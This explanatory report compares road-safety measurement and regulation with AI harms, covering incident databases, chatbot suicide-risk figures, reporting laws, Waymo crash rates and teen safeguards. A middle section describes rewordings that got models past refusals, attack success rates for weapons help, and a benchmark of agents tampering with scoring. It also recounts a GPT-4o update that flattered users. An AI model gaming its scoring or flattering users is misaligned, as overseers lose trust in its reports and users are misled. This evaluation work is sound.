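FARS does not measure driving, so to calculate death rates, researchers divide its death counts by the Federal Highway Administration's estimates of miles driven. FARS also records when and where each crash happened and where the victims were sitting, which makes it possible to evaluate laws. For example, researchers can compare front-seat with rear-seat deaths after a seat belt law. Kahane's estimate of lives saved also relied on FARS. NHTSA's *Fatality Analysis Reporting System (FARS) Analytical User's Manual 1975-2014* lists other uses, including finding problem areas and weighing the costs and benefits of safety measures.

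The census began seven years after the first federal vehicle standards took effect, so it has no records from before them. A similar census of AI harms would be most useful if it started before the rules it was meant to evaluate.

### What AI incident databases can show

Nobody keeps a comparable census for AI. The AI Incident Database is a public collection of cases submitted by volunteers, mostly from press reports. On 13 October 2025, it held 1,200 incidents, described in 5,300 reports, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

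The number of incidents in such a database depends on how dangerous each use is, how much people use AI, and how likely a case is to be reported. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one user in a million each year and the press covers one case in ten. With 100 million users, 100 people are harmed and the database gains 10 incidents. If the number of users doubles and journalists become twice as likely to cover a case, the database gains 40 incidents, four times as many, even though the risk to each user is the same.

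California's records can be used to test how well press reports follow events, because companies that test automated cars there must report their collisions and the miles they drive. Abraham and colleagues compared the monthly collision reports since 2019 with the incidents involving automated cars in the database. The correlation was only 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Allowing for slow press coverage raised it to 0.199 at most.

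The test is a little unfair because the database also covers incidents outside California and crashes of Teslas that a human was supervising. But the state recorded up to 22 collisions in a month and the database never had more than four incidents, so the database was unlikely to reflect monthly changes in collisions.

When Abraham and colleagues divided the database's incidents by the autonomous miles driven in California, the rate appeared to fall. They take this as a sign that more driving, not more danger, explains the number of incidents. However, the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), so the rate may not have changed.

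Deepfakes have no equivalent of miles driven. Abraham and colleagues instead used the number of "stars" that users gave eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Stars work like bookmarks and don't show how many deepfakes anyone made. After adjusting for stars and media attention, the researchers found that the risk rose in March 2022, a year before reported incidents surged, and stayed high. They acknowledge that this describes reporting relative to the availability of tools, so it can't show how the risk per deepfake changed.

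These limits are easily lost when the figures reach the public. In 2026 a post on the AI Incident Database's blog called deepfake fraud "a default business model". Four days later, *The Guardian* reported in a headline that a "study" had found such fraud happening on an industrial scale. The databases are better suited to showing that a kind of harm exists, which takes only a few well-documented cases.

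### Suicidal planning in ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI has published a figure that does account for use. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning. ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) reported that this was about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users at the time.

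OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026 but did not update the earlier 0.15% share. Applied to 900 million users, that share would be about 1.35 million people, though it may have changed since it was measured.

The 0.15% measures how often risk is present in conversations, not how much harm ChatGPT causes. Similarly, a roadside survey that finds 2% of drivers over the alcohol limit can't show how many crashes alcohol caused. Many of the people OpenAI counted were probably suicidal before they opened ChatGPT. A conversation may have led some of them to a crisis line and made others worse.

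Suppose that, without ChatGPT, 1,200 of the 1.2 million would have attempted suicide soon afterwards. Whether the conversations prevented 240 of those attempts or led to 240 more, OpenAI's figure would still be 0.15%.

Changes in the share are also hard to interpret. It could fall because fewer users are in danger, because those in danger have stopped confiding in ChatGPT, or because the company has changed its detection method. False positives could also inflate the share. If the method wrongly flagged 0.05% of 800 million users, that would be 400,000 people, a third of the total.

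To measure harm, researchers would need to know what happened to these people and to similar people who did not use a chatbot. FARS can match a driver's toxicology report with a death certificate. Chatbot companies hold the conversations, public authorities hold the death records, and no national system links the two. Linking them would raise a serious privacy problem, since few people would expect a government researcher to read what they had told a chatbot in a crisis.

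### What AI companies must report

Mandatory reports could replace press coverage as a source of data on AI harms, but the main American laws are aimed at disasters. The table lists the reporting duties under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

| Law | Who reports | Deadline | Applies from | Does harm to one person count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | January 2026 | Only in narrow cases |
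| RAISE Act | Developers of the largest models | 72 hours | January 2027 | Only in narrow cases |
| AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | Developers | Without undue delay | August 2025 | Yes, if serious |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers | 15 days, or 10 after a death | December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, if serious |

California's SB 53 mainly covers catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. One person's death or injury also counts, but only if it results from the developer losing control of a model or from someone stealing or tampering with the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A chatbot that encouraged one user's suicide would not normally qualify. New York amended its law to follow California's closely.

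The European definition of a serious incident is much broader. It includes a single death, or serious harm to one person's health, even if the AI system was only an indirect cause. The high-risk category covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. The EU had planned to apply its high-risk rules from August 2026, but lawmakers agreed to postpone them until December 2027 for most uses and August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws cover.

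An ordinary chatbot is not usually a high-risk system, but the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce this duty since August 2026. It could cover a suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot. Whether the company reports such a case would depend largely on how readily it accepts that its model contributed, because it will often be the only one with the evidence.

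From July 2027, California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, will require companies to tell the state each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. That number could rise because more users were in danger or because the chatbots had become better at detecting them, and a regulator could not tell which from the count alone.

None of these laws requires a company to report how much people used its system. The laws may produce more complete counts than press reports do, but regulators would still need usage figures to calculate a rate.

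### Counting driverless-car crashes

In 2021 NHTSA issued a Standing General Order requiring companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles if the automation was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash. The agency mainly wanted to find defects, but the order also created the only national record of driverless-car crashes.

At first the order covered almost any contact. An amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 set minimum levels of property damage, similar to those for crashes that human drivers must report to the police. This makes new reports easier to compare with human crashes. The number of reports should also fall even if the cars drive no better, so a trend that spans the change would be misleading.

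In *Rise of the machines*, a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) filtered the older reports so that they could be compared with human drivers' police reports. The 1,692 reports from July 2021 to December 2024 described only 977 separate incidents, because companies often filed several for the same one. After the researchers removed incidents on private property, cases of manual driving and events such as a parking gate hitting a car, 736 remained. From the descriptions, they judged that a reasonable person would, or might, have reported 159 of these crashes to the police. Using all 1,692 reports in that comparison would have overstated the number of crashes more than tenfold.

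The order does not require companies to report how many miles their cars drive. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs the largest American robotaxi service, publishes its mileage, but the other companies publish little or none. Of the 159 crashes, 64 involved Waymo cars with no human driver and 41 involved driverless cars from Cruise, a competitor that stopped driverless operation in 2023. Without Cruise's mileage, nobody can tell from these figures which company's cars crashed more often per mile.

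*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a paper on automated driving systems (ADS), works without the missing mileage data by comparing the mix of crash types. This lets it include every company, but it can't show whether any of them is safer than human drivers. A company's cars might have a high share of rear-end crashes only because they have so few crashes of every other kind.

### Waymo and human drivers

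*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025) is a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, the study found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes than with human drivers over the same distance. The biggest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

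Teoh and colleagues checked Waymo's record using a different method. Waymo has also extended its own figures to June 2026, by which time its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The rates below are crashes per million miles, and those for human drivers exclude freeways.

| Source | Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–24 | Serious enough to report to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
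| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–24 | Any injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | −81% |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The two sources give similar figures for how much lower Waymo's injury rate is, but different figures for how often human drivers injure someone. Waymo's estimate of the human rate is two and a half times the institute's overall and more than five times as high in San Francisco (6.71 against 1.27). Waymo raises the human figure by 47% to allow for unreported injury crashes. It also adjusts the figure for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since taxis spend much of their time in busy areas. Both adjustments are reasonable, but they have a large effect on the result. Even without them, Waymo's rate of 0.67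 would be 55% below the institute's human rate of 1.49, though the two figures cover different years and cities.

Insurance claims don't depend on what people tell the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for drivers in general. The reductions were 86% and 90% relative to drivers of the newest cars, which have modern safety equipment. These were liability claims, so they probably leave out many crashes in which the other driver was clearly to blame.

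These results have several limitations. Nearly half of the 64 Waymo cars in the institute's study were empty, so they had no passengers to injure. The cars didn't use freeways during the period. The institute's researchers also had to judge which crashes a person would have reported, often from vague or partly redacted descriptions. And the results differ by city. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 3% higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven little.

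There is much less evidence about deaths. The companies reported no fatal crashes during the institute's study period, but Waymo drove only about 50 million miles in that time. Human drivers in the same areas would have about 1.1 fatal crashes on average over that distance, with a one-in-three chance of having none. At that rate, the 271.3 million miles driven by June 2026 would lead to about six fatal crashes, which is still a small number for measuring a difference.

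The average crash rate for human drivers includes those who are drunk, tired or distracted. Sober, attentive drivers would be a harder standard to beat, but the average is the right comparison for estimating what happens when driverless trips replace ordinary ones. Robotaxis could also add to traffic, partly by driving around empty. At the institute's crash rates, they would have to drive more than three miles for every human mile they replaced before total crashes rose.

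Even so, this evidence is much better than what we have for chatbots, and it supports a fairly strong conclusion about Waymo. That conclusion can't be extended to other companies, which may have worse records and, if so, less reason to publish their mileage. Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require standardised monthly mileage reports from every operator. They also warn that reading every crash description by hand will become impossible as fleets grow.

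A good crash rate can also hide particular failures. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that Waymo had recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway trips after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. Its cars had also repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. Such mistakes may never appear in the crash rate if no crash follows, even though the next one could kill a child crossing the road.

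### The Cybercab inquiry

Tesla put a small number of its Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. The car has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, but Tesla certified that it met all applicable federal standards. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) states that the agency will examine how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that some standards did not apply.

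Unlike Tesla, Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox petitioned NHTSA for an exemption and received approval in July (Stan, 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*). Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA, thought the agency had made clear that it expected driverless-car makers to seek such an exemption. She called Tesla's decision to ignore this "gobsmacking" (Bode, 2026, *Musk's Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards*).

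On 10 September NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests that the company had to answer under oath, including one about the braking standard, which requires a foot control. *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (Lambert, 2026) put the amount at stake at $139 million. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reported that Tesla answered after NHTSA extended the deadline to 30 October, but that the public version of its reply is a single sentence declaring the entire file confidential.

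The inquiry is about whether the car complies with written standards, not how often it crashes. A car without a brake pedal might be safer than one with a pedal and still be illegal to sell. Tesla does not publish the mileage outsiders would need to check its safety, and its reply is confidential, so they cannot judge its legal argument either.

### New rules for driverless cars

NHTSA is already rewriting some of the standards at issue. In June 2026 it proposed dropping the requirement for a manual brake pedal in vehicles that humans will never drive, though these vehicles would still have to meet the standard's braking performance requirements. The agency has begun eight such rulemakings in the past year, including ones on mirrors, lighting and windscreen wipers. The existing standards remain in force until the rulemakings are finished, according to Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe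 into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026).

NHTSA also plans rules on "behavioral competencies", with tests of how automated cars perform on the road, because the present standards include little about how software should behave in traffic. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Bloomberg in an interview republished by Claims Journal that he wanted tests objective enough for a manufacturer to know with certainty whether its vehicle passes. He hopes to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Waymo's trouble with school buses suggests one thing to test. A test could find that fault before anyone was hurt, whereas a crash rate only counts injuries after they happen.

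## Can AI systems have crash tests and built-in protection?

Cars already have objective tests of the kind NHTSA wants for driverless software. A laboratory drives a car into a barrier and measures the forces on a dummy, and engineers can use the results to predict what would happen in real crashes. Researchers disagree about whether tests of AI models can support similar predictions.

### The case against AI crash tests

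*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest argument that AI systems can't be crash-tested the way cars are. A car that protects people at 100 km/h should also protect them at any lower speed, because physics explains how speed and the car's structure affect the outcome. No comparable theory links an AI model's answer to one request with its answer to the next. A model can also do well on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, by picking up on accidental features of the questions. Nobody knows which variables determine a model's answers, so testers can't tell which ones to cover.

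To demonstrate the problem, Stanovsky and colleagues took 160 requests from AIRBench, a collection of 5,694 dangerous requests that a safe model should refuse, with ten from each of 16 categories, including self-harm and illegal drugs. They put each request in 20 slightly different forms, changing details such as capital letters or the polite opening phrase but not what the user was asking for. They gave every version to eleven models, which produced 35,200 responses (11 × 160 × 20), and used another AI model to judge whether each response was a proper refusal.

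For most models, the safety score differed by at least 5 percentage points between the best and worst wordings. For Mixtral 8x7B, the gap was 20 points, equivalent to 32 of the 160 requests. Some models refused to give advice on suicide with one wording but gave it with another.

The gap between the best and worst of 20 wordings exaggerates the error in a typical test, and the AI judge may have made some mistakes. The models were also fairly small, with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and most dated from 2024. Their scores can't be applied to the much stronger models behind today's main chatbots, but the argument about the missing theory doesn't depend on those scores.

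The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, has newer results for current models. One of its benchmarks measures how often a deliberate attack gets past a model's safeguards and obtains help with chemical weapons. A single attempt succeeded 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons, the rates were 2.9% and 6.2%. In a public contest in November, attackers' success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% to 11.4% across 24 models.

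These attackers were trying much harder than someone who changes a few capital letters, so the best safeguards have probably become much stronger, although the two tests are too different to compare directly. Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success. If each attempt had an independent 0.3% chance of success, 100 attempts would give a 26% chance of succeeding at least once. At 11.4%, ten attempts would give a 70% chance.

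### Testing without a theory

Physics guarantees less about how a car will do in untested crashes than the objection implies. A car that does well at one speed will probably do well at lower speeds in the same kind of crash, but the insurers' institute ran another test and found that cars with a strong driver's side often had a weaker passenger's side.

Testers can also estimate how often a system fails even if they don't know why it fails. If a chatbot safely handles every conversation in a random sample of 3,000 with users in crisis, testers can be about 95% confident that it fails in fewer than one such conversation in 1,000. Waymo's crash record is the same kind of evidence. Nobody can predict what its software will do at every junction, but after enough miles its injury rate is fairly clear.

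An estimate like this applies only to the version tested and to users like those in the sample, so it is more useful for accidents than for misuse. A person in crisis doesn't choose words to defeat the safeguard, so the average over many wordings is informative, whereas a fraudster can keep rewording a request until it works. Outside testers also have to write their own crisis conversations, because the companies hold the real ones and outsiders can't draw a random sample of them.

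Stanovsky and colleagues also favour checks after release. For high-risk uses, such as medical diagnosis and driverless cars, they would require human oversight and audits of what the system does in practice. For lower-risk uses, such as image generation, they would rely on warnings to users, like the labels on hazardous household products.

Neither half of this proposal fits the harms to individuals very well. Waymo's cars have about 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, so it would be hard to justify putting a human supervisor back in each one. And a warning to the user of an image generator does not protect the person who appears in a sexual deepfake.

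### Who would do the testing?

In an essay for The Regulatory Review, Kevin Frazier proposes a counterpart to the insurers' institute, an "emerging risk regulator" covering AI, quantum computing and geoengineering. He wants it to keep making its tests harder and to publish results in terms that buyers understand. But he doesn't say which tests it should use, and choosing them is the hardest part if Stanovsky and colleagues are right.

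Gray Swan has already built part of such a system. Its researchers write the tests, run them on each new release and publish the results. By early December they had 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. They keep the questions private so that developers can't train models on them, which makes it harder for a company to improve only the part being tested. But this also means outsiders can't judge whether the questions are any good.

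The tracker also repeats its tests. One benchmark measures how often AI agents cheat on a task, for example by tampering with the scoring. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that it uses 25 scenarios and runs each variant five times. The tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and dark patterns (manipulative design) are closer to the injuries a parent or a patient would worry about than the tests for cheating and weapons are. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, another Google model, scored 17.0% for sycophancy and 30.7% for dark patterns.

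A second body, the Youth AI Safety Institute, is aimed at families. Common Sense Media (2026), a non-profit that rates films and games for parents, launched it in May and modelled it on independent crash-test ratings. Duffy reports in *Child safety lab launching ‘independent crash testing’ for AI tools* that the institute has an annual budget of $20 million. Duffy thinks AI will be much harder to rate than cars, because a chatbot has many uses and may change every week or month.

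The institute's funders include Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, though it says they have no influence over its findings. The insurers who fund car crash tests gain when cars become safer, but AI companies benefit from good ratings whether or not their products deserve them. So far, the funding does not seem to have won OpenAI favourable treatment, as the institute gave ChatGPT its worst rating in October.

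Outsiders also can't yet check chatbot ratings against real injuries, which would require linking conversations to death or hospital records. Car crash-test scores passed this kind of check when Kahane compared them with real injuries.

### Safeguards that need no action, and those that do

Some chatbot safeguards are passive and others protect nobody until a parent or user sets them up. The table sorts the main ones.

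| Safeguard | What someone must do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis response, such as offering a helpline | Nothing | The chatbot has to recognise the danger |
| Age prediction | Nothing, unless it wrongly flags an adult | It can miss teenagers |
| Content limits for teenagers | Nothing | The company has to know or guess the user's age |
| Ban on open-ended companion chats for minors | Nothing | The same |
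| Reminders to take a break | Nothing | Users can ignore them |
| Alerts to parents, and hours when the chatbot is off | Parent and teenager link their accounts | Few families may do so, and the teenager can unlink |

Three of the passive safeguards depend on knowing whether a user is a child. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates this from the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, and when and how the person uses ChatGPT. If the model estimates that the user may be under 18, ChatGPT limits content such as graphic violence, sexual or romantic roleplay and depictions of self-harm. OpenAI says it applies the safer settings when it is unsure of a user's age.

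That choice protects more teenagers but restricts more adults. An adult whom the system wrongly classifies as a teenager can prove their age by giving Persona, an outside company, a live selfie or a government identity document. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, Persona deletes these within seven days and OpenAI never receives them. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that adults were getting stuck in teen mode and that many minded having to share more personal details to get out of it.

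These complaints show that the mistake happens but not how often, and neither of OpenAI's descriptions gives an error rate. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so, as with alcohol detectors in cars, even a small error rate would affect millions of people. Each mistake is less serious than being unable to start a car, because the adult can still use the chatbot.

Parental controls, like seat belts before laws required people to wear them, protect only those who choose to use them. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. A parent who has linked accounts with a teenager can set quiet hours, change some features and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. The security company Bitdefender points out that the teenager can unlink at any time, which ends both the alerts and the restrictions. Teenagers who most need help may be among the least willing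 to link their accounts.

In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, Torney and Radesky draw on experience with social media to argue that parental controls don't help most families because people don't understand or adopt them. For ChatGPT itself, they could not find out how many families had linked accounts, how quickly alerts arrived or how often the system failed to send one. The Youth AI Safety Institute, where Robbie Torney leads evaluations, then set out to answer these questions through testing.

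### What happened when outsiders tested ChatGPT

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections and features that it turns on for accounts it knows or suspects belong to someone aged 13 to 17. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* tested ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch, using the same prompts and kinds of account each time.

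Some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay. But after the launch, ChatGPT failed to direct the user to crisis support in more than one in four of the conversations where the institute thought it should have. It fell below the institute's 95% threshold on three of the five most severe kinds of harm. Some protections worked less well than before the launch.

Age prediction also failed in the test. Testers registered accounts as adults and used them over many days, but ChatGPT never moved these accounts to teen mode, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. The result doesn't show how often the system detects real teenagers, because the testers were adults imitating them and the system also looks at habits that are hard to fake, but this is a weaker excuse for failing to act when users state their age directly.

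The most disputed result concerns alerts to parents. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and none triggered an alert. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics. The institute infers that the system responds to a history of such conversations rather than to how serious a message is.

According to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), OpenAI replied that most of the testing may have happened before the parental controls were fully active. Both explanations fit the pattern, since an account with weeks of history has also had weeks for its controls to become active. The institute confirmed that its accounts were in teen mode, but parental controls are a separate layer. OpenAI's reply does not explain the missed crisis referrals, which don't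 depend on a parent.

A car tester would seldom face this dispute, because a carmaker can't easily argue that the safety features of a car on sale weren't switched on yet. A chatbot company, by contrast, controls what each account receives and can change it during the test.

An earlier test, Zhu's *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls*, used a simulated teenager's account. Some safeguards worked as intended, but Zhu also found delays in enforcement, exposure to risky content and gaps in how ChatGPT established age. Zhu works for the Family Online Safety Institute, a separate organisation, so the concern about age comes from more than one tester.

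### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers "companion chatbots", which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs. It excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service, and bots that can discuss only a video game. A general chatbot such as ChatGPT probably falls within the definition, because people use it for company.

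Operators must have a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. They must publish details of the protocol. They must also tell users that the chatbot is software if a reasonable person might think otherwise.

For minors, the operator must also tell them that they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct. Three hours seems long for someone in crisis, who may get a harmful answer within minutes.

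The law requires a protocol but, unlike most vehicle standards, doesn't set a result that the product must achieve, such as the share of people in danger it must identify. People injured by a violation can sue, so a court might have to decide whether a protocol that misses one in four people in danger is enough.

The protections for minors apply only to users who the operator "knows" are minors. A teenager who registers as an adult may get none of them. The law doesn't specify whether an estimate that a user is probably 15 counts as knowledge. If it does, a company that tries to estimate its users' ages takes on duties that a less careful competitor avoids.

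New York also has a companion-chatbot law, but California's was the first with protections designed for minors, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. Courts can also impose requirements. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* reported that in August 2026 a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul its protections for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram, including those involving AI chatbots.

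A stricter California bill, described in Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*, would have barred companies from offering chatbots to minors unless they could ensure that the chatbots wouldn't engage in harmful conversations, such as ones encouraging self-harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it because it might have kept children from using AI at all. He had a point, because no company can currently ensure what a model will say in every conversation. Companies could meet a limit on how often their chatbots fail, and their compliance could be tested.

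The GUARD Act, a bill that two US senators introduced in 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify users' ages. Public Knowledge, a group that campaigns on technology policy, thinks the bill defines AI companions so broadly that it would shut minors out of almost every chatbot. The group also objects that companies would have little reason to make their products safer for adults. This is a serious weakness because suicidal adults also confide in chatbots.

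Public Knowledge prefers separate, safer versions for teenagers, but the test results for ChatGPT for Teens weaken the case for them, at least until such versions work better. Character.AI, whose users talk with invented characters, has already chosen something closer to a ban. It faced a lawsuit after a 14-year-old user killed himself. The company first gave minors a more restrictive model, then announced that from 25 November 2025 they could no longer have open-ended conversations with its chatbots, though they could still make stories and videos. This removes the risks of those conversations for every minor the company identifies, along with any benefits.

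### Can a company recall a model?

Some owners never bring a recalled car in for repair, whereas a company that runs its own chatbot can replace the model without asking users to do anything.

In April 2025, OpenAI recalled an update to GPT-4o, the model that most ChatGPT users were then talking to. It finished releasing the update on 25 April, and users quickly complained that the model flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI found that the update could also encourage anger and rash decisions, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April. A rollback like this can reach nearly every user within days, which would be remarkably fast for a car recall.

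The episode supports the case for testing after release. OpenAI later acknowledged that its formal tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests the company used to decide on a release specifically measured flattery, and it released the model. The public found the fault in about three days, but only by being exposed to it.

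But no regulator ordered OpenAI to act, and no rule defined what counted as a defect, so the company decided for itself that the fault was serious enough. Users had complained loudly about the flattery, which gave it a commercial reason to respond. It would have less reason to withdraw an update that users enjoyed but that harmed a small number of them. No rule required it to contact people who might have acted on the model's advice, whereas a carmaker must write to every owner of a recalled car.

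Withdrawing a model can also provoke opposition. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected that the company brought the old model back for paying customers within days. Some had become attached to GPT-4o's manner, which was part of what made it risky. Congress also gave way when car owners objected to the seat-belt interlock, but they were complaining about a nuisance, while some GPT-4o users felt they were losing a friend.

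A developer can't withdraw copies of a model that people have already downloaded. This is a problem for all 11 models in the test by Stanovsky and colleagues. Anyone who wants to misuse such a model has a reason to keep the old version after a corrected one comes out.

Investigators can buy a recalled car and crash-test it years later. But once a company replaces an AI model that only it runs, outsiders can no longer test the version that caused the harm, unless a rule requires the company to keep a copy and give them access.

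## Can people who misuse AI be deterred as drink-drivers were?

Someone determined to misuse AI can often find a product with weak safeguards, so governments have turned to the threat of punishment, as they did with drink-driving. That threat worked best when drivers believed the police would catch them. Sexual deepfakes and impersonation fraud are useful tests of whether it can also deter AI misuse, because both harm individual people and can be punished with prison.

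### What the deepfake laws forbid

The main American law is the Take It Down Act of May 2025, which made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of someone, including deepfakes, without their consent. If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must show that the victim is identifiable, that the image is not a matter of public concern, and that the publisher meant to cause harm or actually caused it, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. Beck's *The Rabbit Hole*, a review of the first cases, gives the maximum sentence as two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor.

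The offence covers publishing a deepfake or threatening to, but not making one and keeping it private. In England and Wales, sharing a sexual deepfake without consent was already a crime, and since early 2026 it has also been a crime to create one of an adult or ask for one. A creation offence resembles drink-driving law, which punishes the driver before anyone gets hurt. But police are unlikely to find an image that never leaves its maker's computer, so most cases will probably still begin when somebody else sees the image.

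### The first federal cases

Beck counted three people charged under the Act by July 2026, 14 months after it became law. This count excludes prosecutions under state deepfake laws, which almost every state has.

The first person convicted under the Take It Down Act was James Strahler, an Ohio man who sent women threats and AI-generated sexual images of themselves. One victim went to the local police after almost two weeks of messages. The police questioned Strahler two days later, and he confessed. Cole (2026), in *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, reported that he faced misdemeanour charges in January 2025, left jail and went back to harassing his victims. He faced more charges in April and still continued. The FBI took over after other women came forward in June. He pleaded guilty in April 2026, and in September a judge sentenced him to 15 years.

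Police identified Strahler very quickly, but neither of the first two sets of charges stopped him. He resembles drivers who keep driving drunk after a conviction. The serious penalty came 20 months after the first charges, and the Take It Down Act's maximum is too low to account for most of it. Strahler had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse. Someone who only publishes deepfakes of adults can expect far less than 15 years.

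The FBI arrested the other two defendants, men from New Jersey and Texas, in May 2026. The US Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* alleges that one published at least 360 albums depicting about 90 women, and the other about 113 albums depicting about 50. Both are presumed innocent. If the allegations are true, they posted for about a year before their arrest, and the New Jersey man's albums drew millions of views. According to Beck, the FBI linked him to the account by comparing his profile picture with motor-vehicle records. A more careful person could have avoided being identified this way by using a different picture.

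In the Act's first year, the risk of federal arrest for publishing sexual deepfakes looks smaller than the risk that failed to deter many American drunk drivers in the 1970s. At the 1978 estimate of one arrest per 2,270 drunken trips, someone who drove drunk once a week had about a 2.3% chance of arrest in a year. Three defendants in 14 months would mean the same risk only if about 110 people in the whole country were publishing sexual deepfakes. The real number is unknown but almost certainly much higher. State prosecutions would raise the risk, and federal ones will probably become more common as investigations finish.

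### Removing the images

Since 19 May 2026, the Act has also required platforms to remove an intimate image, and any identical copies they know of, within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, enforces this duty and takes complaints through a website (FTC, 2026). Before the deadline, it wrote to 15 large platforms, including Meta, TikTok and X. The FTC then warned 12 sites that offer to undress people in photographs, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026). The penalty can reach $53,088 per violation, so a platform that ignored 100 valid requests could owe up to $5.3 million if each counted separately.

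The FTC does not appear to have sued anyone under the Act yet, and there is no public count of the images that platforms have removed. A high count could mean that victims were getting help or that platforms were removing whatever anyone complained about. Cole notes that free-speech advocates fear the 48-hour limit invites abuse, since a platform in a hurry may delete lawful pictures too.

Authorities have also shut down whole websites.

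| Action | Target | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Federal charges, to July 2026 | Three people | One sentenced, two charged |
| FTC warnings, May 2026 | 12 "nudify" sites | No lawsuit apparent |
| Federal seizure, June 2026 | Two web addresses, hundreds of thousands of images and videos | One arrest, in France |
| Manhattan seizure, September 2026 | 12 sites depicting more than 1,200 people | No charges announced |

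The federal seizure began with a tip from Italian police. American investigators gathered evidence and passed it to France under an international convention on cybercrime, and French police arrested a man in Nice. Borders don't always protect offenders, then, but this arrest took three countries and involved a site that depicted heads of state. An ordinary victim can't expect that much effort. In the Manhattan case, the district attorney declined to say whether charges would follow (Greig, 2026, *Manhattan DA takes down 12 AI deepfake porn sites*).

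Closing a site protects the victims whose images it hosts, even if nobody goes to prison, at least until the images reappear elsewhere. But it does little to deter people who uploaded them under false names and lost only an account.

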